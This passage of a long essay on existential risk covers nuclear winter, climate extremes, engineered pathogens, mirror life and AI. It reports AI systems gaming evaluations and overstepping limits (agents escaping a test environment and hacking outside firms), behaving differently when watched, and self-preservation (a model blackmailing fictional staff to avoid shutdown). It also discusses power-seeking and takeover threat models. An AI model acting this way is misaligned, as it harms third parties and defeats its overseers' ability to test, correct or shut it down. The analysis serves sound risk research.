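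New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty. American officials have wanted a successor to include China, which would make it harder to negotiate because China has a much smaller but growing arsenal and has refused to join such talks. Decades of restraint can therefore lapse when relations between rivals worsen, which weakens the case for expecting low risk to last.

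Scientists acted earlier in the case of mirror life. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in the journal *Science* against making bacteria from mirror images of life's normal molecules, because immune systems might fail to recognize them. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria without strong evidence of safety. Some of the researchers had hoped to build mirror cells. They expected the technology to be at least a decade away, so they were giving up a distant research goal rather than a profitable industry. Nobody yet knows whether their restraint will hold once these bacteria become easy to build.

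In all these cases, restraint required relatively little sacrifice. CFCs had substitutes, generals doubted the value of biological weapons, and the superpowers could give up thousands of warheads and still deter an attack. Fairly few actors had to agree, at least at first. Verification made a large difference, as the contrast between nuclear arms control and the Soviet biological program shows. Foresight mattered most for mirror life, whereas the nuclear treaties came after years of visible danger. Four cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that restraint depends more on how much people must give up and whether they can detect cheating than on how wise they are.

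### The dispute over pacing AI

AI developers are now trying to restrain a technology that is far more profitable than CFCs. In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, doubted that humanity's institutions were mature enough for the power AI would bring. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with 50 million inhabitants more capable than any Nobel laureate, and warned that it might turn hostile or that terrorists or a dictator might use it. But he rejected the view that disaster was inevitable and recommended limited rules until there was evidence for stronger ones. He called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", according to Quartz.

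Evidence came within months. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement did not ask for an immediate slowdown. A few days later, it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

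The statement described the trap in the payoff table, saying that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explicitly compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. It reported that American companies and policymakers feared losing the lead to China, and that about 40% of the stock market's value depended on expectations about AI. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate their pace.

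In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown pointless, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behavior from the weak models they had. By 2026 he believed that even one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators, but limits on the pace of progress depended on its rivals' agreement.

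David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology, told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel, and argued that product liability already disciplined them. He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic".

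An agreement between two American companies would not bind their competitors in the United States or China, so Sacks's advice does not remove the incentive to race. Liability makes companies pay after they cause harm, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after an extinction. Liability therefore suits frequent, moderate harms much better than rare, enormous ones. If Sacks is right that the danger is small, however, neither weakness matters much.

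Others doubted that the industry should set its own limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. At the White House on 29 September, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

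In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argued that competition can also reward safety. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This is his account of his own company, and he does not consider the effect sufficient. He proposed laws to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit how fast AI systems could build their successors. He still opposed a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

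Under the proposed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Anthropic had already delayed some releases and put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A company can evidently slow down a little on its own, although six weeks is short.

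Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that benefits the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits but businesses that make small custom models cannot. For example, a $10 million compliance bill would be trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $5 million. Lawmakers could exempt small models, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, especially models that anyone can download and modify.

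A rule can favor a large company and still make people safer. DuPont stood to profit from selling substitutes for CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer anyway. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to examine who would pay for his rules and who could enter the market afterwards, but it does not show that the rules would fail.

AI has one clear advantage over the earlier cases, in that only a few companies can build the most capable models. Evaluators embedded in those companies could make checking easier there. Checking between countries remains difficult, although the United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The main obstacle is that restraint would mean giving up far more than it did for CFCs or mirror life.

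By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first proposal, Congress had passed no new law. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, says in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the newly elected Congress want stricter rules but may face a presidential veto. This delay is too short to prove that politics has failed, since the ozone treaty took effect fifteen years after the first scientific warning. But Amodei warned in September that, within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, governments have much less time to act than they had with CFCs.

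## Nuclear war and climate change as routes to extinction

A technology that governments fail to control could cause an enormous disaster without ending humanity. To judge whether such a disaster could cause extinction, we need to know what would start it, what would kill people, who would survive, and whether the survivors could rebuild.

### Why killing 99% differs from killing everyone

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A disaster that killed 99% of them would leave 82 million, which is probably close to the world's population 3,000 years ago. To leave only 4,000 people, the threshold in Cooper's model of biological attacks, a disaster would have to spare just one person in two million. Two successive disasters that each killed nine-tenths of the people still alive would kill 99% of the population, but it would take more than six to leave 4,000 people.

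The last survivors would also be harder to kill than the first victims. Bombs and fires kill people in cities, but the people left afterwards live far from any target. Famine eases as people die, because fewer people share the remaining food. These survivors might be islanders, herders or people with large stores of food, and only something that reached everywhere and outlasted their supplies would kill them. But one bad harvest or an ordinary disease could wipe out a group of a few hundred long after the original disaster had passed.

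### From detonations to famine

A nuclear war could begin with a deliberate attack, a false alarm or a conventional war that escalates. In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. But both countries took steps to avoid escalation. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles kept at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

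The explosions might kill hundreds of millions of people, but most of humanity lives far from any likely target. The danger to everyone else comes from smoke. The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can set fire to buildings kilometers away. If enough material burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. Sunlight heats the dark particles and lifts them higher. The ground below becomes darker, colder and drier, and crops fail.

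In 2022, climate scientists and food researchers modelled this chain for six hypothetical wars, which put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. They used a global climate model to estimate the changes in temperature, sunlight and rainfall, and fed these into models of ocean fishing and of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat). They then calculated how many people each country could feed two years after the war, assuming that international trade in food had stopped, that people had eaten all stored food, and that half of the grain normally fed to livestock went to people. The table shows three of the six wars.

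| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Fall in crop calories | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 | up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 | about 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

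In the largest war, average cropland temperature falls by as much as 14.8°C. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C cooler during the last ice age. Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, described a simulation of nuclear winter in which about 75% less sunlight reaches the ground and precipitation declines by 58%.

The famine figures could be too high because the researchers left out greenhouses, hardier crops and unusual foods such as seaweed, and counted people killed by the bombs among those needing food. The figures could also be too low because they leave out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination, and damage to crops from ultraviolet light. Even after the 500-weapon war, the world would grow enough food for everyone if countries used trade to share it equally, wasted none and gave people all the grain meant for animals. Many of the deaths would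 therefore depend on politics as well as the weather, though countries at war are unlikely to share food this way.

### How much soot would rise

These figures assume that the soot reaches the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about whether it would. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the 100-weapon war at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Their fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual assumption of 5 million, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometers, where weather soon removes it, so no nuclear winter followed. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes directly at a height of 9 to 13 kilometers, their climate model showed about as much cooling as earlier models had. The two sides therefore largely agree about how soot at high altitude would affect the climate, but disagree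 about how much soot the fires would send that high.

The climate effect depends heavily on how much fuel there is to burn. Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, modeled the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. In their simulations, when 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square meter of city, the soot soon left the atmosphere and the world did not cool. With 160 kilograms per square meter and a hundred such fires at once, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The soot affected sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

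Los Alamos also simulated its smoke plumes in dry air, but water vapor releases heat when it condenses, which helps a plume rise. In 2022, atmospheric scientists calculated that a dry plume in the tropics would reach the stratosphere only if it was at least 60°C hotter than the surrounding air at a height of about one kilometer. Their simulated firestorms were at most 30°C hotter, but the plumes reached the stratosphere when moisture was added. The Los Alamos result therefore probably understates the risk from cities that do burn in firestorms, but it remains unclear how many modern cities would.

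Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling from nuclear war, while those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. The same split appeared in the 1980s, when Carl Sagan, who helped introduce the idea of nuclear winter, argued with Edward Teller of Livermore, a weapons laboratory. Such laboratories have an interest in the answer because a surprise attack is a poor strategy if the smoke would starve the attacker's own population. But Livermore's more recent results do not fit the pattern neatly, since some show severe fires cooling the Earth.

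*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by the US Congress, did not take a side in the dispute. The committee ran no simulations, and its instructions excluded radioactive fallout. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities burn and in how societies respond to hunger and disruption. It recommended that different research groups model the same set of wars, with 1, 150, 400 or 2,000 warheads. It thought countries would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. The 4,400-weapon war in the table is more than twice as large as the committee's largest. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

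### Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

The best case that nuclear war could cause human extinction starts with larger arsenals. The nine nuclear states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. That total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. That was the ninth annual rise in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). SIPRI expects the total to start rising too. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country.

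Diplomacy has done little to change this direction. In November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

A war with far more weapons than today's could produce more soot than anyone has modeled in detail. The National Academies also mention that the cold might last long after the smoke clears, because spreading ice reflects sunlight and could keep the planet in ice-age conditions. Distance would not guarantee safety from radiation either. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulated regional war in which about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material carried by soot fell in the Southern Hemisphere.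 Countries that could still grow food might then face radiation, armed conflict and millions of refugees.

The strongest argument that a nuclear war could not end humanity comes from the famine study that produced the figure of 5.3 billion. The study covered a population of 6.7 billion, so even the largest war it modeled left enough food for about 1.4 billion people. Australia could still feed its people, mainly because its wheat harvest would change little or even increase, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Fish catches would fall less than harvests. More bombs might not do proportionally more harm, because extra smoke would have little effect once most of the sunlight was already blocked.

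Other effects look much smaller than the famine. Soot damages the ozone layer, and *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates up to 75,000 extra deaths over a century after a war that produces 5 million tonnes of soot. The paper does not measure the harm to crops and wild plants.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from early 2024, Ord said he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, but that arsenals were likely to grow, perhaps by a lot. For now, the case against extinction is stronger. Reducing the 1.4 billion people spared by the famine to 4,000 would mean killing all but one in 350,000 of them, and nobody has identified what would do that. But the models don't include the breakdown of governments, medicine and industry, so 1.4 billion is not a forecast of how many people would survive.

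### Whether the survivors could rebuild

If 1.4 billion people did survive, the world would have about as many people as in the late nineteenth century. They would also have modern crops, libraries, tools and cities full of refined metal. The Black Death is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because it killed between a third and a half of Europeans within a few years, yet most of their kingdoms, towns and farms carried on. The peoples of the Americas fared far worse after 1492. They lost perhaps nine-tenths of their population over a century or more, and their largest states fell, although conquest caused much of this. None of these societies depended on electricity, fertilizer factories or parts from the other side of the world.

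Survivors would not need to recover quickly. A population of 82 million growing by 1% a year would return to 8.2 billion in about 460 years. At 0.1% a year, it would take about 4,600 years, which is still short compared with the hundreds of thousands of years humans have existed. A collapse would count as an existential catastrophe only if something permanently prevented recovery.

The most commonly suggested obstacle to recovery is a shortage of fuel. People have already extracted much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach, so cheap energy would be scarcer in a second industrial revolution than in the first. Yet some shallow coal remains, and people who knew that generators and solar panels were possible would have a great advantage over those who had to invent them. Scarce fuel might slow recovery by centuries without stopping it. A more troubling problem is that a civilization that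 recovered would eventually rediscover nuclear weapons and have to survive another time of perils.

### Emissions, sensitivity and the extreme tail

Climate change comes from ordinary economic activity, so it needs no attacker or accident to start it. Ord breaks the problem into how much carbon people emit, how much warming that carbon produces, and how much damage the warming does. The amount of warming depends on climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. Without feedbacks, it would warm by about 1.2°C. The real figure is higher and harder to calculate because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, and because clouds also change.

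If S is the sensitivity and C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, the eventual warming is roughly

S × log₂(C/280),

where 280 is the concentration before industry. The formula leaves out other greenhouse gases, and the full warming takes centuries to arrive.

If the carbon dioxide concentration reached 940 parts per million, about the level in 2100 on the highest of the standard emission pathways, a climate sensitivity of 3°C would give 5.2°C of warming and a sensitivity of 5°C would give 8.7°C. At 540 parts per million, close to a middle pathway, the same sensitivities would give 2.8°C and 4.7°C. Extreme warming therefore requires both a high concentration and a high sensitivity, and both have become less likely.

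Ord reports that emissions are heading somewhere between the two lowest of the four standard pathways. For about forty years, scientists had put the likely range of climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance that it was higher. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C and considers it 95% likely that sensitivity is below 5°C. Low sensitivity also became less likely, but only the worst outcomes matter for extinction. People made the future safer by cutting emissions below what they would have been, whereas the new sensitivity range means that the danger was always smaller than previously estimated.

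The existential risk lies in this extreme tail because moderate warming, however many people it harms, leaves most of the planet habitable. People already live in places whose average temperatures differ by more than 30°C. Heat becomes deadly even to healthy people in the shade when the air is so hot and humid that sweat no longer cools them. The usual limit is a "wet-bulb" temperature of 35°C, measured with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, although people may die at lower values. Climate scientists estimated in 2010 that some regions would cross that limit at about 7°C of global warming, and that most of the places where people now live would cross it at times at 11 or 12°C. Even then, people could live in the far north and south and on high ground.

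### What a runaway greenhouse would need

Two more extreme states could make the whole planet uninhabitable. One is a runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans evaporate completely. A warming planet normally radiates more heat to space until it again emits as much energy as it absorbs. But a very humid atmosphere can release only about 280 watts per square meter, and a planet that absorbed more sunlight than that would keep heating up. Earth absorbs about 240. Carbon dioxide traps outgoing heat but adds no sunlight, so it could close the gap only by removing enough of the clouds and ice that reflect sunlight. The Sun is slowly brightening and may cause a runaway greenhouse in about a billion years.

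A moist greenhouse is less extreme. The surface temperature settles at perhaps 60°C, and water vapor rises high into the atmosphere, where ultraviolet light splits it and the hydrogen escapes to space. The oceans would take many millions of years to disappear, but the heat would kill people long before that.

The strongest argument that climate change could end humanity rests on the possibility of a moist greenhouse and on feedbacks that scientists may have missed. Modelers have simulated a moist greenhouse with about 1,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, on a simplified planet covered entirely by ocean. People could raise carbon dioxide to that level if they burned fossil fuels for long enough, and thawing soils would add more. Models are also least reliable for climates far hotter than any scientists have measured.

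However, the concentration of carbon dioxide is now about 430 parts per million, and even if it rose by 3 parts per million every year, it would take more than 350 years to reach 1,500. About 50 million years ago, the air probably held more than 1,000 parts per million and the world was at least 10°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, yet the oceans remained and mammals flourished. People would also have generations to move, change their crops and stop burning fossil fuels, whereas a nuclear winter would arrive within weeks. Extinction through heat alone therefore seems even less likely than extinction through nuclear war, which itself has no known pathway.

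### How one disaster can make others more likely

Researchers call something a risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely without having to cause one directly. Suppose all other dangers together carry a 10% chance of catastrophe over a century, and severe warming raises that chance by a tenth, to 11%. The extra percentage point would be ten times as large as a 0.1% chance that heat itself killed everyone.

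War is the most obvious way climate change could contribute to extinction. When a heatwave ruined Russia's harvest in 2010, its government banned wheat exports and world prices rose. India and Pakistan depend on the same rivers, and India suspended their water-sharing treaty in April 2025, two weeks before the fighting in May. An attack on tourists in Kashmir, not a drought, set off that crisis, but scarcer water would give both countries more to lose in the next one.

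Disasters can also weaken the institutions that people need to control other dangers. Ord had expected a clear threat to unite humanity, and the COVID-19 pandemic did for a few months, before people divided along familiar national and political lines. After a nuclear war, frightened governments might abandon what remained of arms control and build whatever weapons they could, including biological ones.

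A nuclear war could either raise or lower later risks. A war that destroyed laboratories and chip factories would delay engineered pathogens and advanced AI, perhaps by decades. The delay would make humanity safer only if the survivors used it to build better controls, which would be hard while they were struggling to feed themselves.

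## Engineered pathogens and advanced AI as routes to extinction

Ord and most other writers who consider existential risk high attribute most of it to engineered pathogens and advanced AI, mainly because these would be harder to outlast or escape than other threats. A nuclear winter would end when the smoke cleared, and people could move away from deadly heat. But a contagious disease multiplies in its victims and travels with anyone who flees, and an AI system with hostile goals could find survivors and change its plans. People who wanted everyone dead could also direct a pathogen or an AI system at the last refuges.

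### Why natural diseases seldom kill a whole species

Biologists reviewed 833 plant and animal extinctions since 1500 and found that disease had contributed to only 31. A pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to spread, so natural selection often favors milder strains. Each death also leaves fewer hosts to infect, and some hosts usually have protective genes. In 1950, the Australian government released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but within a few years milder strains had become common and rabbits had begun to evolve resistance.

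One exception is a skin fungus that has probably wiped out about 90 species of amphibians, partly because it survived on species that tolerate it when its victims became rare.

Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would probably miss some people. Let R be the number of people whom each case infects at the start of an outbreak. If people mix at random and never change their behavior, the fraction z who eventually catch the disease satisfies

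z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

With R = 3, about 94% of people catch the disease and some 490 million escape infection. With R = 10, roughly 370,000 escape. More people would probably escape in a real outbreak, because frightened people stay at home and some communities have little contact with the rest of the world.

### What design could change

Someone who designs a pathogen can ignore the pressures that shape natural ones, and could try to combine dangerous traits that evolution rarely brings together. An attacker could also release several diseases in many places. These possibilities are the best reason to doubt that the history of natural pandemics is a good guide to the risk from engineered ones.

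But designers face limits too. Severe illness keeps people in bed, where they infect fewer others, whether the disease is natural or engineered. After release, natural selection would favor the variants that spread best, which might not be the deadliest. Nobody could test beforehand whether an engineered pathogen would kill a whole species. Despite its large staff, the Soviet biological weapons program worked mainly with known diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, none of which could end humanity.

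Laboratory accidents have a longer record than attacks. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 closely matched strains from about 1950, which suggests that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Ord considers a laboratory escape a very plausible cause of COVID-19 and notes that credible investigations are about evenly split. But an accident usually releases one agent in one place, and the researchers involved want to stop it. An attacker could choose the most harmful agent available and try again if the first attempt failed. Attacks may therefore account for more of the extinction risk, even though accidents may be more common.

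However, very few attackers would want extinction. Governments want weapons that spare their own people. Amodei adds that a contagious disease would probably infect the attacker and would be hard to aim at particular enemies. He still calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and a dangerous motive has to arise only once.

Isolation can work very well against an ordinary pandemic. In 1918, the governor of American Samoa closed its ports to keep out influenza, and none of its roughly 8,000 people died of the disease. Neighboring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost more than a fifth of its population.

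Suppose 100 communities each have an independent 5% chance of escaping a pandemic. The chance that none escapes is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But their fates might not be independent. If there were a 10% chance that an attacker or wild animals would spread the disease to every community, the chance that none escaped would be at least 10%, however many communities there were.

No known pathogen comes close to causing human extinction. An engineered pandemic could conceivably kill billions of people, but killing everyone would probably require either a long, deliberate campaign or an organism that did not depend on human hosts.

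### Mirror life

A mirror bacterium might be such an organism. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists can already make individual mirror molecules, which interest drug developers because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

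The same property that would make mirror-image molecules useful in medicine could make a mirror-image organism dangerous. Enzymes and parts of the immune system recognize molecules by their shape, so they may fail to recognize mirror-image ones. Researchers warned in December 2024 that mirror bacteria might escape the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check, as well as many immune defenses in people, animals and plants. Mirror bacteria could not digest much ordinary food, but they could use some nutrients that have no handedness. If they could grow in soil and water, they could reach isolated people without an infected traveler, and they might also destroy crops.

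Amodei writes that mirror bacteria could, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. He suggests that a far more capable AI might help someone create them sooner than the researchers expected.

These fears rest on inference from how molecules fit together, and the researchers want nobody to perform the experiment that would settle the matter. The danger may be smaller than feared, because some immune defenses do not depend on handedness and an organism with such a narrow diet might grow too slowly to compete with well-adapted bacteria.

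The warning has been largely well received. Scientists and policy experts discussed it at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Few scientists have defended making them, but researchers disagree about how far short of a living mirror cell research should stop. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who makes mirror-image molecules, has argued that mirror cells are so remote that broad restrictions would mostly harm useful research. Others want to stop before anyone builds a complete mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, because that would bring a mirror cell much closer.

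### How much AI helps with dangerous biology

AI could increase the number of possible attackers by helping more people make known pathogens, or it could help experts design new ones. The second route matters more for extinction, since no known pathogen could plausibly kill everyone.

In the laboratory experiment by Hong and colleagues, too few novices completed the core tasks to show whether AI helped or hurt. The results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Among novices who stayed for the full eight weeks, 80% of those with AI grew cells, compared with 63% of those with only the internet.

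Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalyzed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), a study for the research organizations SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models had frequently given wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. Wrong advice had therefore held novices back as well as poor manual skills, and newer models have already reduced that problem. AI helps novices more with work they can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one virology test, their average score rose from 5% to 28%.

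Anthropic also tested how much its model Claude Mythos 5 helps experts. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each teamed up with a skilled AI user to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outscored every team with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but the teams finished them in 16 hours.

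Anthropic inferred that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to show this reliably, because if all of them had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without AI, so the graders could only estimate the time saved.

In a separate trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. The model helped considerably, but Anthropic recorded arithmetic errors and invented figures presented as confidently as real ones. The company concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a skilled team's work on a new biological weapon but could not replace most world-class experts, because it was weak at original ideas and at recovering from serious errors. Anthropic called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It rated the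 catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* objected to the evidence for a similar conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1. It pointed out that the tests with human experts may have involved fewer than ten people, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons.

Even a good design needs laboratory work, and AI is less useful there. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, cut off just before the scientists chose their next experiment. The two best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the scientists decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*,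 describes a survey in which scientists reported using AI heavily but getting less help from it in the laboratory. About 41% of the 637 respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Companies also block dangerous requests, but dangerous and legitimate research can look alike. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape immunity. The same research could have led to better vaccines. Safeguards can also fail for simpler reasons. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic left its biological filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months.

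### How people could lose control of AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument about loss of control into six claims, which Thorstad (2026) criticizes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first two are that by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own, and that they will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The last three are that some misaligned systems will seek power over people, that they will eventually disempower humanity as a whole, and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

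The claims about capability and incentives look much more likely to be true now than when Carlsmith made them in 2021. In January 2026, Amodei thought his "country of geniuses" might be only one or two years away. He expected its AI systems to work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

AI models can develop unintended goals because developers do not write goals into them directly. Developers reward certain behavior during training, and the reward may not match what they want. In one simulation, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. A model can also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored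 the chests.

More money, computing power and influence make almost any goal easier to reach, and an AI system cannot reach its goal after someone has switched it off. Agents with very different final goals therefore have reason to pursue the same means, which philosophers call instrumental convergence.

Engineers can normally retrain or shut down a faulty AI system, but not if they notice the fault too late or the system can stop them. Tests may not reveal a fault in time. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested. When researchers altered another model internally so that it treated a test as real, it behaved worse. Other AI systems might not provide a reliable check, because companies train them by similar methods, which could fail in all of them at once.

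An AI system that took control could cause extinction by killing people to prevent resistance, or by using so much land and energy that nobody could survive. Remote islands would offer little protection if the system had years to search for survivors. It might instead keep people alive with no way to regain control, which would be permanent disempowerment.

### Whether AI would seek that much power

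Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but argues that this does not show that AI systems would pursue it, let alone pursue enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A slight misalignment, such as slightly overvaluing green tea, would not make an AI system dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, the system would have to care so little about people that it would permanently disempower them to gain power.

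Thorstad thinks that many examples of misalignment come from systems too simple to be a guide to advanced AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumors so that it can test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, which rejected it because the aim was to save lives.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the argument with mathematics. They measured the power of a situation, or state, by how well an agent could do from there on average, over many possible sets of rewards:

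Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the total value of the best course of action from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. They proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, a state that leaves more options open gives at least as much power as one that leaves fewer open.

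For example, suppose a patient agent can shut down or choose among nine other states, and must then stay in the state it picks. If we assign ten different rewards to the ten states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward one time in ten, so the agent avoids shutdown in 90% of cases.

Thorstad responds with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces shutdown with a large set of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If there are 91 of these states and still nine others, 91% of random assignments favor Dreamland. By the same reasoning, designers could make most AI systems safe by giving them the option of entering Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all 91 states as much the same, but this gives up the method of counting states, which was the reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

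His more fundamental objection is that goals are not assigned at random. Most ways of rearranging a kind person's values would produce a criminal, but that does not mean the person nearly became one, because upbringing shapes people's values. Training similarly shapes the values of AI systems.

This objection succeeds against the theorem, which does not model training. The argument from what language models say is weaker, because a model can describe the right action and then do something else. Ord observed in 2024 that language models had solved the problem of giving AI enough information about human values, but that developers still had to make AI care about those values. In an experiment Amodei describes, researchers told Claude it would be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other companies often did the same.

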